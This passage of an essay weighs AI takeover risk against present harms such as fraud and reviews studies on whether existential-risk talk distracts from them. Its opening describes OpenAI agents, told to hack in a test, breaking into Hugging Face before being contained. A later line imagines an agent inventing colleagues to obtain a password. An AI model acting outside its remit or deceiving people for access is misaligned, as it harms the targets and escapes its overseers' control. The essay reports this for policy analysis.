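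But the agents were trying to do well on a hacking test, so the attack doesn't show that they were seeking power. It also doesn't show that they could have kept control of anything once people were trying to stop them, and OpenAI moved to contain them as soon as it knew. Nobody has yet observed an AI takeover. To control human affairs, an AI system would need much more than the ability to break into one company. It would also need money, equipment and the ability to survive a determined effort to shut it down, or enough human allies to supply them.

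Schneier wrote in a 2021 essay that a world full of AI hackers was still a science-fiction problem, though one with visible precursors, and that entirely autonomous AI cyberattacks were years away. That was a fair forecast, since five years passed. He thought an AI that hacks as an unintended way of reaching its goal was more dangerous than one instructed to hack, because people might never find out. The OpenAI agents were instructed to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face.

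One incident can't show how often such incidents happen, and the list of known cases may be incomplete. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that incidents like this could go unreported in Europe if regulators interpret the Act too narrowly. It cites two others that came to light only later: a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

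The incident weakens the argument that manipulation deserves priority simply because its harms are already observable. By that standard, AI systems acting outside human control now deserve attention too. Still, fraud and faulty records have damaged many thousands of lives, which is far more harm than a break-in at one technology company has caused.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

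The remaining premise is that attention to a takeover takes attention away from manipulation. The UK's House of Lords took roughly this view. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The House also accepted that catastrophic risks, though less likely, could not be ruled out.

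Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe make people less concerned about the harms AI already causes. In three online experiments in 2024, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain one of three sets of five news headlines, or no headlines. One set was about catastrophes AI could cause, another about harms it was already causing, and the third about its benefits. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

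The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. People in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

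One result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

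Their experiments tested individuals who had just read five headlines. A participant can easily worry about both dangers, but a ministry that hires ten more people to test for loss of control can't spend the same salaries on fraud. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point in a review of the debate. It considers the result good evidence that worrying about one danger doesn't simply distract individuals from the other, but not evidence of what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

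To establish distraction at that level, a critic would need to show that talk of existential risk caused the neglect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds a weakness in each step of the argument. One version holds that such talk produces hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and may have caused the talk of existential risk too. Even if the talk did attract money, that money would not necessarily come from work on present harms. The paper gives more weight to the worry that technology executives who resist regulation and propose to regulate themselves could distract from those harms.

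Nobody seems to have traced budgets closely enough to settle the matter. Some spending would help against both dangers. A company that requires separate confirmation of unusual requests is better protected against both a fraudster with a cloned voice and an AI agent that invents colleagues to get a password. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments make society more resilient instead of restricting what AI companies can release. They also find that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. If so, people who worry about fraud and people who worry about a takeover may be competing for less money than either group needs, and persuading one group to worry less would not necessarily help the other.
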